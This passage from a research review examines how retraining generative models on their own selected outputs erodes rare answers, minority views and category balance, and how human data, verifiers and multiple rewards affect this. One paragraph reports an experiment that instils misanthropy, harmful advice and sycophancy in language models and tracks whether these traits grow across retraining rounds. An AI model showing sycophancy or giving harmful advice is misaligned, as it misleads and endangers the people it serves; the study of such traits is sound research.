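With no human data and the milder preference, the rare answer loses about a fifth of its probability each round and falls to 0.6 percent after ten rounds. With any fixed human share above zero, the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts. At a human share of 10 percent, the loop is therefore stable, but the rare answer has lost nearly two thirds of its probability. Keeping the answer at 4 percent requires a human share of about 43 percent, and keeping it at 4.5 percent requires about 63 percent. These shares are smaller than those required when sampling at a temperature of 0.7, but a developer who both samples at a low temperature and selects outputs would face both biases.

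Showing raters more candidates lowers the rare answer's share somewhat further. If their relative preference stays the same, the 1.8 percent in the table falls to 1.5 percent with four candidates and 1.3 percent with an unlimited number. A reward model that always scores the common answer higher lowers the share more. With two candidates, the rare answer is selected only when both candidates give it, and at a 10 percent human share it settles at 0.5 percent.

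### How selection raises the reward

Ferbach's group analysed this kind of loop for any set of outputs. Each output *x* has a reward r(x) and a weight W(x) = e^r(x), and a rater who sees *K* candidates picks each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example above, the rare answer has a weight of 2 and the common one a weight of 3. If *h* is the human distribution, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = a·h(x) + (1 − a)·pₜ(x)·Hₜ(x),

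where Hₜ(x) is the factor by which selection makes *x* more or less common. It equals *K* times the probability that *x* wins against K − 1 other outputs of the current model, so it can never exceed *K*.

With no human data, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of the weights) / (largest weight).

The average weight cannot exceed the largest weight, so the variance must shrink to zero. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

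When *K* is very large, *t* rounds of this loop give the same result as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The strength of the penalty in that run is 1/*t*, so each extra round of selection lets the model move further from its original distribution.

To test the theory, the researchers retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10. In each round, it produced 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose, the mix of categories still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. A rule meant to select for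 quality can therefore change the content as well.

### What mixing in human data guarantees

Adding human data to every round limits how far selection can take the model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop starts at the human distribution and the synthetic-to-human ratio λ is below 1/(K − 1), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the human data never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

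The condition is that the human share must exceed (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates raters choose between. The threshold is 50 percent for two candidates, 75 percent for four and 90 percent for ten. The paper also proves that the average weight stays above its level in the human data, so the developer keeps some of the benefit of selection. In its CIFAR-10 test with a human share of two thirds, the categories stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

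The limit on the divergence is too loose to guarantee that a rare answer survives. With a human share of two thirds and two candidates, it allows a divergence of 0.69, but losing an answer that humans give 5 percent of the time produces a divergence of only 0.05. A developer would need a human share above 95 percent to rule out that loss with this theorem. The floor from the temperature analysis also holds here and is more useful. Every output keeps at least its human frequency multiplied by the human share, so at a share of two thirds, a 5 percent answer stays above 3.3 percent however strongly raters dislike it.

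*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the loop converges under the same condition as the theorem, which does not itself establish convergence. When the human share a is above (K − 1)/K, the loop has exactly one resting point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most K(1 − a). With two candidates (K = 2) and 75 percent human data, the distance at least halves every round. For a finite number of candidates, it is not known whether the loop always converges at lower shares. The two-answer example converges at every human share above zero, so convergence does not always require the condition.

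The required human share rises with *K* because the proof allows for the possibility that selection magnifies any difference between two models *K*-fold. Yet Zhao and colleagues use a different method to show that, with an unlimited number of candidates, any human share above zero is enough if the highest-reward outputs have a positive probability in both the first model and the human data. The rise from 50 to 75 to 90 percent therefore probably reflects the method of proof more than the amount of human data needed for stability.

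Without human data, the loop is sensitive to small changes in the reward. If two outputs tie for the highest reward, both remain, but the slightest change in the reward eliminates one of them. With enough human data, a small change in the reward only slightly shifts the point where the loop settles.

In both papers, the fixed data that stabilizes the retraining loop can come from the first model instead of from people. The same theorems then imply that later models stay close to the first one, including its errors.

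These thresholds concern the outputs the model learns to produce, so a post-training example with a human-written prompt and a model-written answer counts as synthetic. So does a model-written answer that a person chose. For the guarantee to apply, a developer who draws four candidates per prompt needs people to have written more than three quarters of the answers in the training set.

### Raters whose tastes follow the model

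Raters may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the curated loop. After each round, the simulated users' preferences shift slightly towards the new model's average output. Without human data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage comes to dominate, and the users' preferences settle on it too.

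Researchers fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 generator for 20 rounds with users who initially preferred aeroplanes. Without human data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the pictures to more than 95 percent. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 percent human data, all ten categories stayed close to their original shares in both cases. The users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so selection probably accounts for most of the collapse, as it did in the earlier aeroplane test.

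The paper's theorem guarantees a single resting point if the human share is high enough. With the selection strength used in these experiments, that means only about one picture in ten billion can be synthetic. In practice, the generator remained stable with a much smaller human share.

Wei and colleagues also asked which human data to add. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the output, and assumed that pictures of these four categories cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as aeroplanes or cars. The table compares human data spread evenly over the ten categories with a set that their algorithm designed. Each row comes from one run.

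| Human share | Human data | Lowest of the four categories after 20 rounds | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Even | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| 80% | Even | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| 33% | Designed | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The designed set met the target with less than half as much human data as the even set that also met it, but only because it did not represent the human source. Its average cost per picture was 26.8, so it consisted almost entirely of the high-cost categories. A developer can use this method only for outputs already known to be at risk, and has to decide in advance how common each should be.

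### Selecting by several preferences

Some researchers argue that a better choice of selectors can replace human data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop with two conflicting rewards and no human data after the first model. The developer selects each item to keep using one of the two rewards, picked at random, with probability *q* of picking the first. If there are many candidates and each reward strongly favours a different kind of output, the model settles on a mixture in which the share of outputs favoured by the first reward is close to *q*.

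In the two-reward loop, all the candidates for an item are judged by one consistent taste, and each taste selects its own fraction of the kept data. This looks like a way to preserve a minority view, since a group that makes 5 percent of the choices would keep about 5 percent of the output. Zhao and colleagues also allow raters to disagree, but they treat disagreement as random variation that differs from candidate to candidate. It therefore averages out into a single overall reward and doesn't preserve the less popular outputs.

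Whether a rare answer survives also depends on how many candidates each rater sees. Suppose 5 percent of raters always pick the rare answer if they see it, and everyone else picks it only when there is no alternative. When the answer is already rare, its share of the kept data is about 0.05 × *K* times its current probability, where *K* is the number of candidates. It dies out if raters see fewer than 20 candidates, because its supporters seldom get the chance to choose it. With four candidates, it eventually loses about 80 percent of its probability each round. With 30 it settles at about 3 percent, and with 100 it stays close to 5 percent.

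The minority preference also nearly disappeared in the image experiments. Falahati and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 generator for 25 rounds with rewards for two categories and measured the entropy of the categories it produced, which is zero when only one remains. Entropy was 1.10 when the two rewards were used equally, but only 0.04 when the second reward applied 30 percent of the time, about the same as the 0.03 for a single reward. A 70–30 split between two categories would have an entropy of 0.61, so the category rewarded 30 percent of the time had almost vanished. In simpler simulations with Gaussian clusters, the shares did follow *q* closely.

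Balanced selection worked better in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, for 30 rounds on its own answers, which they selected using one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting for either alone damaged the other, while using both equally often kept both at competitive levels. It also preserved more variety in wording, with about 60 percent distinct word pairs, compared with 47 to 49 percent under a single reward. The model still deteriorated, but more slowly, as perplexity on unseen text rose by roughly 6 points, compared with 8 to 9 under a single reward.

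Selecting outputs by several rewards preserves only what at least one of those rewards favours. In a test with three learned measures of picture quality, leaving one measure out of the mixture reduced the variation in that measure almost as much as selecting by a single reward did. An opinion that none of the chosen raters held would also disappear.

### Verifiers in place of human data

Verification has its strongest case where answers are right or wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a model that labels examples, a verifier that keeps some of the labels, and a new model trained only on those. Let φ be the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if the first model's error rate is below

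1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This condition requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones after selection. Without a verifier, the first model can make errors up to 50 percent of the time. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 10 percent of wrong ones raises this limit to 90 percent. Above the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the right rule. The result applies to two-way classification with simple models, where a majority of correct labels is enough to cancel out the errors.

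Feng and colleagues tested verification on a mathematical task, in which a transformer predicts the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix. After training on 200,000 solved examples, it was right to within 1 percent on 20 percent of new matrices. Its 50 leading candidates included a correct answer 60 percent of the time, but the model couldn't identify it, since its most probable candidate was correct only 19 percent of the time. A new model trained on ten million unverified answers did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Even with a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model matched the original.

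A program that checks the model's answers before retraining serves the same purpose as fresh human data in an unfiltered loop, because each answer it rejects adds new information.

The same paper's test on news summaries is less clear evidence that selection can replace people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 12.5 percent of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the best 12.5 percent of its summaries gave a better model than training on all the human ones. But they found the best summaries by comparing each with the human summary of the same article, so they still needed the full human dataset. When a stronger model, Llama-3, selected summaries without the human ones, the results were about as good as choosing at random. Llama-2 did better when it selected the summaries it had given the highest probability.

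Those experiments lasted one round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear regression model retrained over many rounds on outputs that a verifier has filtered. The verifier has its own estimate of the right parameters and accepts an item if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. At first, filtering improves the model because it removes noise. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, regardless of what the first model learned from human data. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

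Yi and colleagues also show how large those gains can be. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own verified output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the verifier, the digits deteriorated badly and lost their variety.

In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the model's own internal representations to identify and remove unrealistic synthetic pictures. They report less collapse than with existing methods on several datasets, without human annotation or extra training compute. Realism is a different aim from keeping every kind of picture at its original frequency, and a filter could improve one while harming the other.

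### Questions that no verifier can settle

A program can check an eigenvalue or run code against tests, and the result does not depend on who wrote the program. No such check exists for whether a tax is fair or when abortion should be legal. Yi and colleagues note that many important settings lack reliable reward functions. The Llama-3 result shows that a good verifier can be hard to find even for summaries, though people broadly agree on what makes one summary better than another.

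Contested questions pose a further problem, because the model needs to preserve the proportion of people who give each answer, and a verifier judges only one answer at a time. Suppose 5 percent of people hold a view and the model expresses it 2 percent of the time. Each statement of that view may be acceptable, and so may each statement of the majority view. A verifier that accepts both at the same rate won't raise the proportion from 2 percent to 5 percent, or stop it from drifting by chance from round to round.

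A small bias in the verifier compounds over repeated rounds of retraining. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of majority answers and 80 percent of minority ones, perhaps because it scores their wording as less polished. Each round then cuts the odds of the minority answer by a ninth. Without human data in the training set, an answer that starts at 5 percent falls to 1.6 percent after ten rounds.

To correct the proportion, a developer would have to compare whole batches of output with what people think, for example with a survey. The survey would serve as a verifier, but it is itself human data, and the developer would need to repeat it if opinions changed. It could replace much of the human-written text in the training set if the developer knew which questions to ask and which answers to look for.

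## Tests on political, social and moral content

To measure how much human data is needed to preserve a range of opinions, researchers would have to vary the share of human data in a retraining loop and track the views in the model's output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, did something close to this for gender bias, though their main comparison covered only two human-data shares. Other experiments tracked political lean, stereotypes or attitudes such as misanthropy, but none compared a range of shares. None scored a model's moral judgements during repeated retraining or compared its output with an opinion survey.

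### Gender bias at two human shares

Taori and Hashimoto trained a model to label photographs from imSitu, a collection of pictures of people doing everyday activities such as cooking. They started with 20,000 human-labelled photographs and added 5,000 more in each round. People labelled some of the new photographs, and the latest model labelled the rest. All the photographs were real, so only the labels could be synthetic.

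For activities where 60 to 80 percent of the human labels were female, the average was about 70 percent, but the first model labelled 90 percent of the people in the pictures as female.

| Human share of each new batch | Human share of the pool after 16 rounds | People labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| First model, human labels only | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20% | 36% | 97% |

More human data helped slightly. But the first model already had 20 points of the bias before it was trained on any synthetic labels, so a higher share of human data would not have removed them.

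This initial bias arises because a classifier normally picks the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of women who are either nurses or doctors, with nothing to show which. If two thirds are nurses, labelling everyone a nurse is right 67 percent of the time, while labelling a random two thirds as nurses keeps the proportion correct but is right only 56 percent of the time. Optimising for accuracy therefore exaggerates the majority's share, much as sampling at a very low temperature does.

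At the same time, mostly male activities became more male. An overall count of men and women could have missed much of the change because the two shifts partly cancel out.

Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on the size of such a bias, measured as the difference from the human figure, such as the extra percentage of female labels. If one training run adds at most δ to the bias already in the data, and *a* is the human share of each new batch, then the model's bias is at most δ/*a*. The bias stays limited because human labels dilute the inherited bias in every round, as human data dilutes the errors in Fu and colleagues' loop.

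The limit applies to any measurable feature of the output, including the share of answers that express a particular view. It holds if the questions stay the same from round to round and δ does not grow with the pool. If each training run shifts a view by at most 1 percentage point, a human share of 20 percent keeps the total shift within 5 points, and a share of 50 percent keeps it within 2. No human share guarantees a shift smaller than δ, because even a model trained only on human data can be off by that much.

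In the gender experiment, δ was at least 20 points. With half the new labels human, the formula allows the model to exceed the human figure of 70 percent by 40 points. That would be more than 100 percent, so the limit doesn't exclude any increase. The limit was more useful in an experiment with small pictures of animals and vehicles, where half the pictures showed dogs and the first model's bias was small. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 points when people labelled half of each new batch and by 0.8 points when they labelled a fifth.

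The researchers ran a similar loop with GPT-2, which completed sentences from the web. A fifth of the new completions in each round came from people. A classifier rated 23 percent of the human completions as toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the model's rate was still 14.5 percent with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5 percent with beam search. Most of the change again happened in the first training run.

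### Which way political content drifts

Retraining can shift political content towards one side, towards the centre, or in no consistent direction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Bias Amplification*, 2024) found a shift to the right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a synthetic version of each article by continuing the title and successive passages of the original, without random sampling. A separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same period, labelled the political lean of the synthetic articles.

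| Source of the articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| Human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| First model, trained on human articles only | 53.7% |
| Synthetic data only, peak in round 6 | 67.6% |
| 10% of the human articles kept in every round, round 10 | 41.9% |
| Accumulating pool, about 9% human by round 10 | 42.7% |

In the loop without human data, centrist articles stayed at about 35 percent of the output, so almost no left-leaning articles can have remained at the peak. The wording also changed. An NBC News article referred to "undocumented immigrants", but every model's version of it, starting with the first, used "illegal immigrants".

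Keeping some human articles clearly helped. But both loops with about 10 percent human data ended closer to an even balance than the first model, which was trained only on human articles, so the human share cannot explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues tested no other shares, so their experiment does not show whether a developer needs more or less than 10 percent.

Wang's group concluded from a second test that human data does not always stop bias from growing. In this test, all the human articles came from centrist outlets. With 10 percent of them kept in every round, text quality held up, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. The group counts this as amplification because it defines bias as an unequal mix of political leanings. Measured against the human data, however, the model improved, because its output moved closer to an entirely centrist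 source, which is the effect human data should have.

Kovač and colleagues saw models' tweets drift towards the political centre over repeated retraining. They sorted tweets that US senators posted in 2021 into left-wing and right-wing sets, then made five collections in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tweets came from the left-wing set. They retrained models on each collection for 20 rounds and used a larger language model to score the political lean of 250 generated tweets per round.

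Tweets at both extremes became rarer, neutral ones became more common, and the proportion of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. Non-political tweets increased only slightly, so the models still generated tweets about politics, but fewer that took strong positions.

The average lean of collections that were strongly left-wing or right-wing moved towards the centre, while a mildly left-wing collection moved further left and a mildly right-wing one crossed over to the left. The shift to the left was stronger when the researchers left out the neutral tweets. They suggest that two tendencies explain these results, one towards neutral content and one towards left-wing content.

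These runs varied the lean of the human data but not its share, and the paper's text does not state how much synthetic data they used. The runs therefore cannot show how much human data would have preserved the extremes. The lean scores are also less certain than the quality scores, because the researchers checked only the quality scores against human ratings.

The models in the two experiments drifted in different political directions, probably because their base models had different tendencies. GPT-2 already produced right-leaning articles nearly half the time before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it. Kovač and colleagues used four newer models, and when they ran each one separately, Falcon moved somewhat further left than the others and Llama moved less far. If the base model causes the drift, the amount of human data needed to counter it depends on how far the model's tendencies are from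 the views in that data. A share of human data that keeps a model close to one country's political debate could therefore be too small for another's.

An attitude can also persist through retraining without any human data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, including misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In each of several rounds, they then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

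Those exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew stronger when the researchers instilled it with 24 examples but faded when they used 26. They also repeated four cases of growth in chat models with new random seeds and a newly trained first model, and the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. Traits that did grow tended to ruin the text, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

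Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. They always marked the latest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse, to imitate users who prefer whatever they have seen most recently. When each round continued from the previous round's model, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text mostly stayed coherent, though sentences became much shorter. The growth largely disappeared when every round restarted from the original model.

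The starting point of each round mattered a great deal in this experiment, and the share of human data played no part. Roe's group suggest adding training on a fixed, curated dataset to the preference loop, but they did not test how much would be enough. Their training sets were small, and they asked only 12 questions per trait, so the results may not hold for a full-scale training run.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

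In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue that bias grows before general quality declines, so developers who monitor only general quality would notice the problem too late. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 professional biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations. They then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated.

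The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In the first, the model completed a human biography from its first 30 tokens, and the training text included the human opening. In the second, the model wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The researchers also trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

To measure gender bias, they asked each model to choose between two occupations for a biography, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. They combined the differences for all 28 occupations into a single gap, in percentage points, that weights large differences more heavily. They also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table counts rounds from the first model, which had trained once on the human biographies.

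| Further rounds | Gender gap: human text only | Gender gap: human openings | Gender gap: whole biographies generated | MMLU: human text only | MMLU: human openings | MMLU: whole biographies generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
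| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 |

With human openings, the gap widened from 13.2 to 20.4 points in four rounds, while training on human text alone kept it between 11 and 13. In the fifth round, the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9 points at the start. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points.

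People had written about 48 percent of the text in these training sets, measured by length, yet the gap still grew. But the human text was always the opening of a biography, so the later training sets contained no examples of how people continue one, which is the part the model had to write. A training set in which half the biographies were written entirely by people might work better. Proskurina and colleagues compared openings of different lengths when they examined the generated text, but they retrained with only one length, so their results do not give a threshold.

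The first round supports the claim about timing. With human openings, the gender gap grew by nearly 3 points while the MMLU score barely changed. The score fell sharply in later rounds, but it fell almost as much in the control model, so most of the drop came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies. Another version of the experiment, which restarted every round from the base model, also supports the claim fairly well. After five rounds with human openings, the gap was 17.9 points and the MMLU score had fallen by only 3 points.

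The perplexity evidence is weaker. Proskurina and colleagues report that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gender gap grew. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model can score well on its predecessor's output because that output is predictable. The control model's perplexity also improved, to 12.0, as it was trained repeatedly on the same biographies. Neither figure measures how well the models predicted human writing outside their training data. A test on new human biographies might have revealed a decline as early as the gender gap did.

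When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back almost to where it started. By the fifth round, however, the MMLU score was no better than guessing, and accuracy on the occupation task had fallen from 80 to 72 percent. The smaller gap was therefore not a recovery, since a model that does badly for everyone can also have a small gap. There were also large changes in individual occupations that the total doesn't show. The gap disappeared for attorneys but grew from 9 to 29 points for nurses and from 1 to 25 for teachers.

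Measures of bias did not always agree either. With human openings, gender bias doubled over five rounds on the SoFA benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching alternative, the preference for stereotypes rose in the first round but ended slightly below its starting level. The tables report one value for each round, without margins of error. The gap for fashion models swung from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men between the fourth and fifth rounds, so changes of a few points may be noise.

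Wang and colleagues argue that bias and falling quality have different causes inside a model. They compared 66 versions of GPT-2 and found 3,243 neurons whose weights changed in step with political lean and 1,033 whose weights changed in step with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons of this kind, so two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 by chance. The small difference suggests that the two problems are largely independent, as the researchers say, but these correlations cannot show that either group of neurons causes either problem.

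### Answers to contested questions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of models' opinions on contested questions, but does not apply it to a retraining loop. The test has 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, drawn from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. A model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o classifies each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the issue. In a sample of 100 answers, its classifications agreed with those of two of the researchers 92 percent of the time.

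Bhatia and colleagues used the questions to track how models changed during a single round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of two popular datasets. Training on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions and answers, hardly changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share in favour of immigration by 15 points.

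Models wrote all the answers in both datasets, yet the same model ended up with different opinions depending on which one it was trained on. The human share limits how much synthetic data influences a model, but the views in the synthetic data determine which way the model's opinions shift.

Later preference training usually changed opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often expressed nearly the same views, so training on them provided little signal to shift the model's opinions. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference training did change the model's opinions. This helps explain why traits grew in Roe and colleagues' preference loop, where the preferred answers came from a model with the trait and the rejected ones from a model without it.

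The test records how a model's answers change. To measure how well a retraining loop preserves human opinion, someone would also have to ask people the same questions and find out what proportions the model should reproduce.

### Why a threshold for average error may not carry over

Most of the thresholds in earlier sections are based on average error, perplexity or FID. A minority view, like a rare category of image, can almost disappear with little effect on these measures.

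Suppose that 5 percent of people hold a view and that the model's probability of expressing it has fallen to 0.55 percent, as in the low-temperature example. The average extra loss on human answers to that question is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.0055) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.9945) ≈ 0.067.

If each answer is 50 tokens long and only the choice of view has changed, the loss per token rises by 0.0013. That would raise a perplexity of 34, the starting value in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, to 34.05, whereas perplexity rose by at least 20 points in their loop without human data. If only one passage in a hundred dealt with the question, this 0.05-point increase would be a hundred times smaller and almost impossible to detect.

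A model's accuracy can improve as it loses a minority view. If 95 percent of people give one answer and 5 percent give another, a model that reproduces this split matches a randomly chosen person's answer 90.5 percent of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer matches it 95 percent of the time, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the model that had lost the minority view.

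Two experiments with overfitting show that perplexity and bias can also move in opposite directions. Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted GPT-2 to its training data, which raised its perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599. But with beam search, the overfitted model's output drifted less over the rounds in both toxicity and a measure of repetition. Wang's group found that overfitting slowed the growth of political bias only in the early rounds, so it is not a dependable remedy.

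Averages can also hide changes in political content. If half the tweets in a collection are strongly left-wing and half strongly right-wing, a model could replace them all with neutral tweets without changing the average lean. Quality scores, which hardly changed for the senators' tweets, can miss such shifts too. Bhatia and colleagues saw no decline on standard benchmarks when fine-tuning changed their models' stances.

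A retraining loop can also stabilize at the wrong distribution, as in the low-temperature example. The minimum amount of human data needed to preserve opinions therefore depends on how much loss the developer will accept, and a stability test does not measure that loss.

Measuring such a loss directly requires many answers to the same question. To distinguish a model that expresses a view 5 percent of the time from one that expresses it 4 percent of the time, a developer would need about 6,700 answers from each, assuming a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 5 percent to 0.55 percent would take only about 210 answers from each model. Kovač and colleagues scored 250 tweets per round, but these covered every subject the senators wrote about. Bhatia and colleagues collected five answers to each question. These samples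 can reveal a broad change in political lean or in attitudes to immigration, but they are too small to show whether a model still expresses a particular uncommon opinion.
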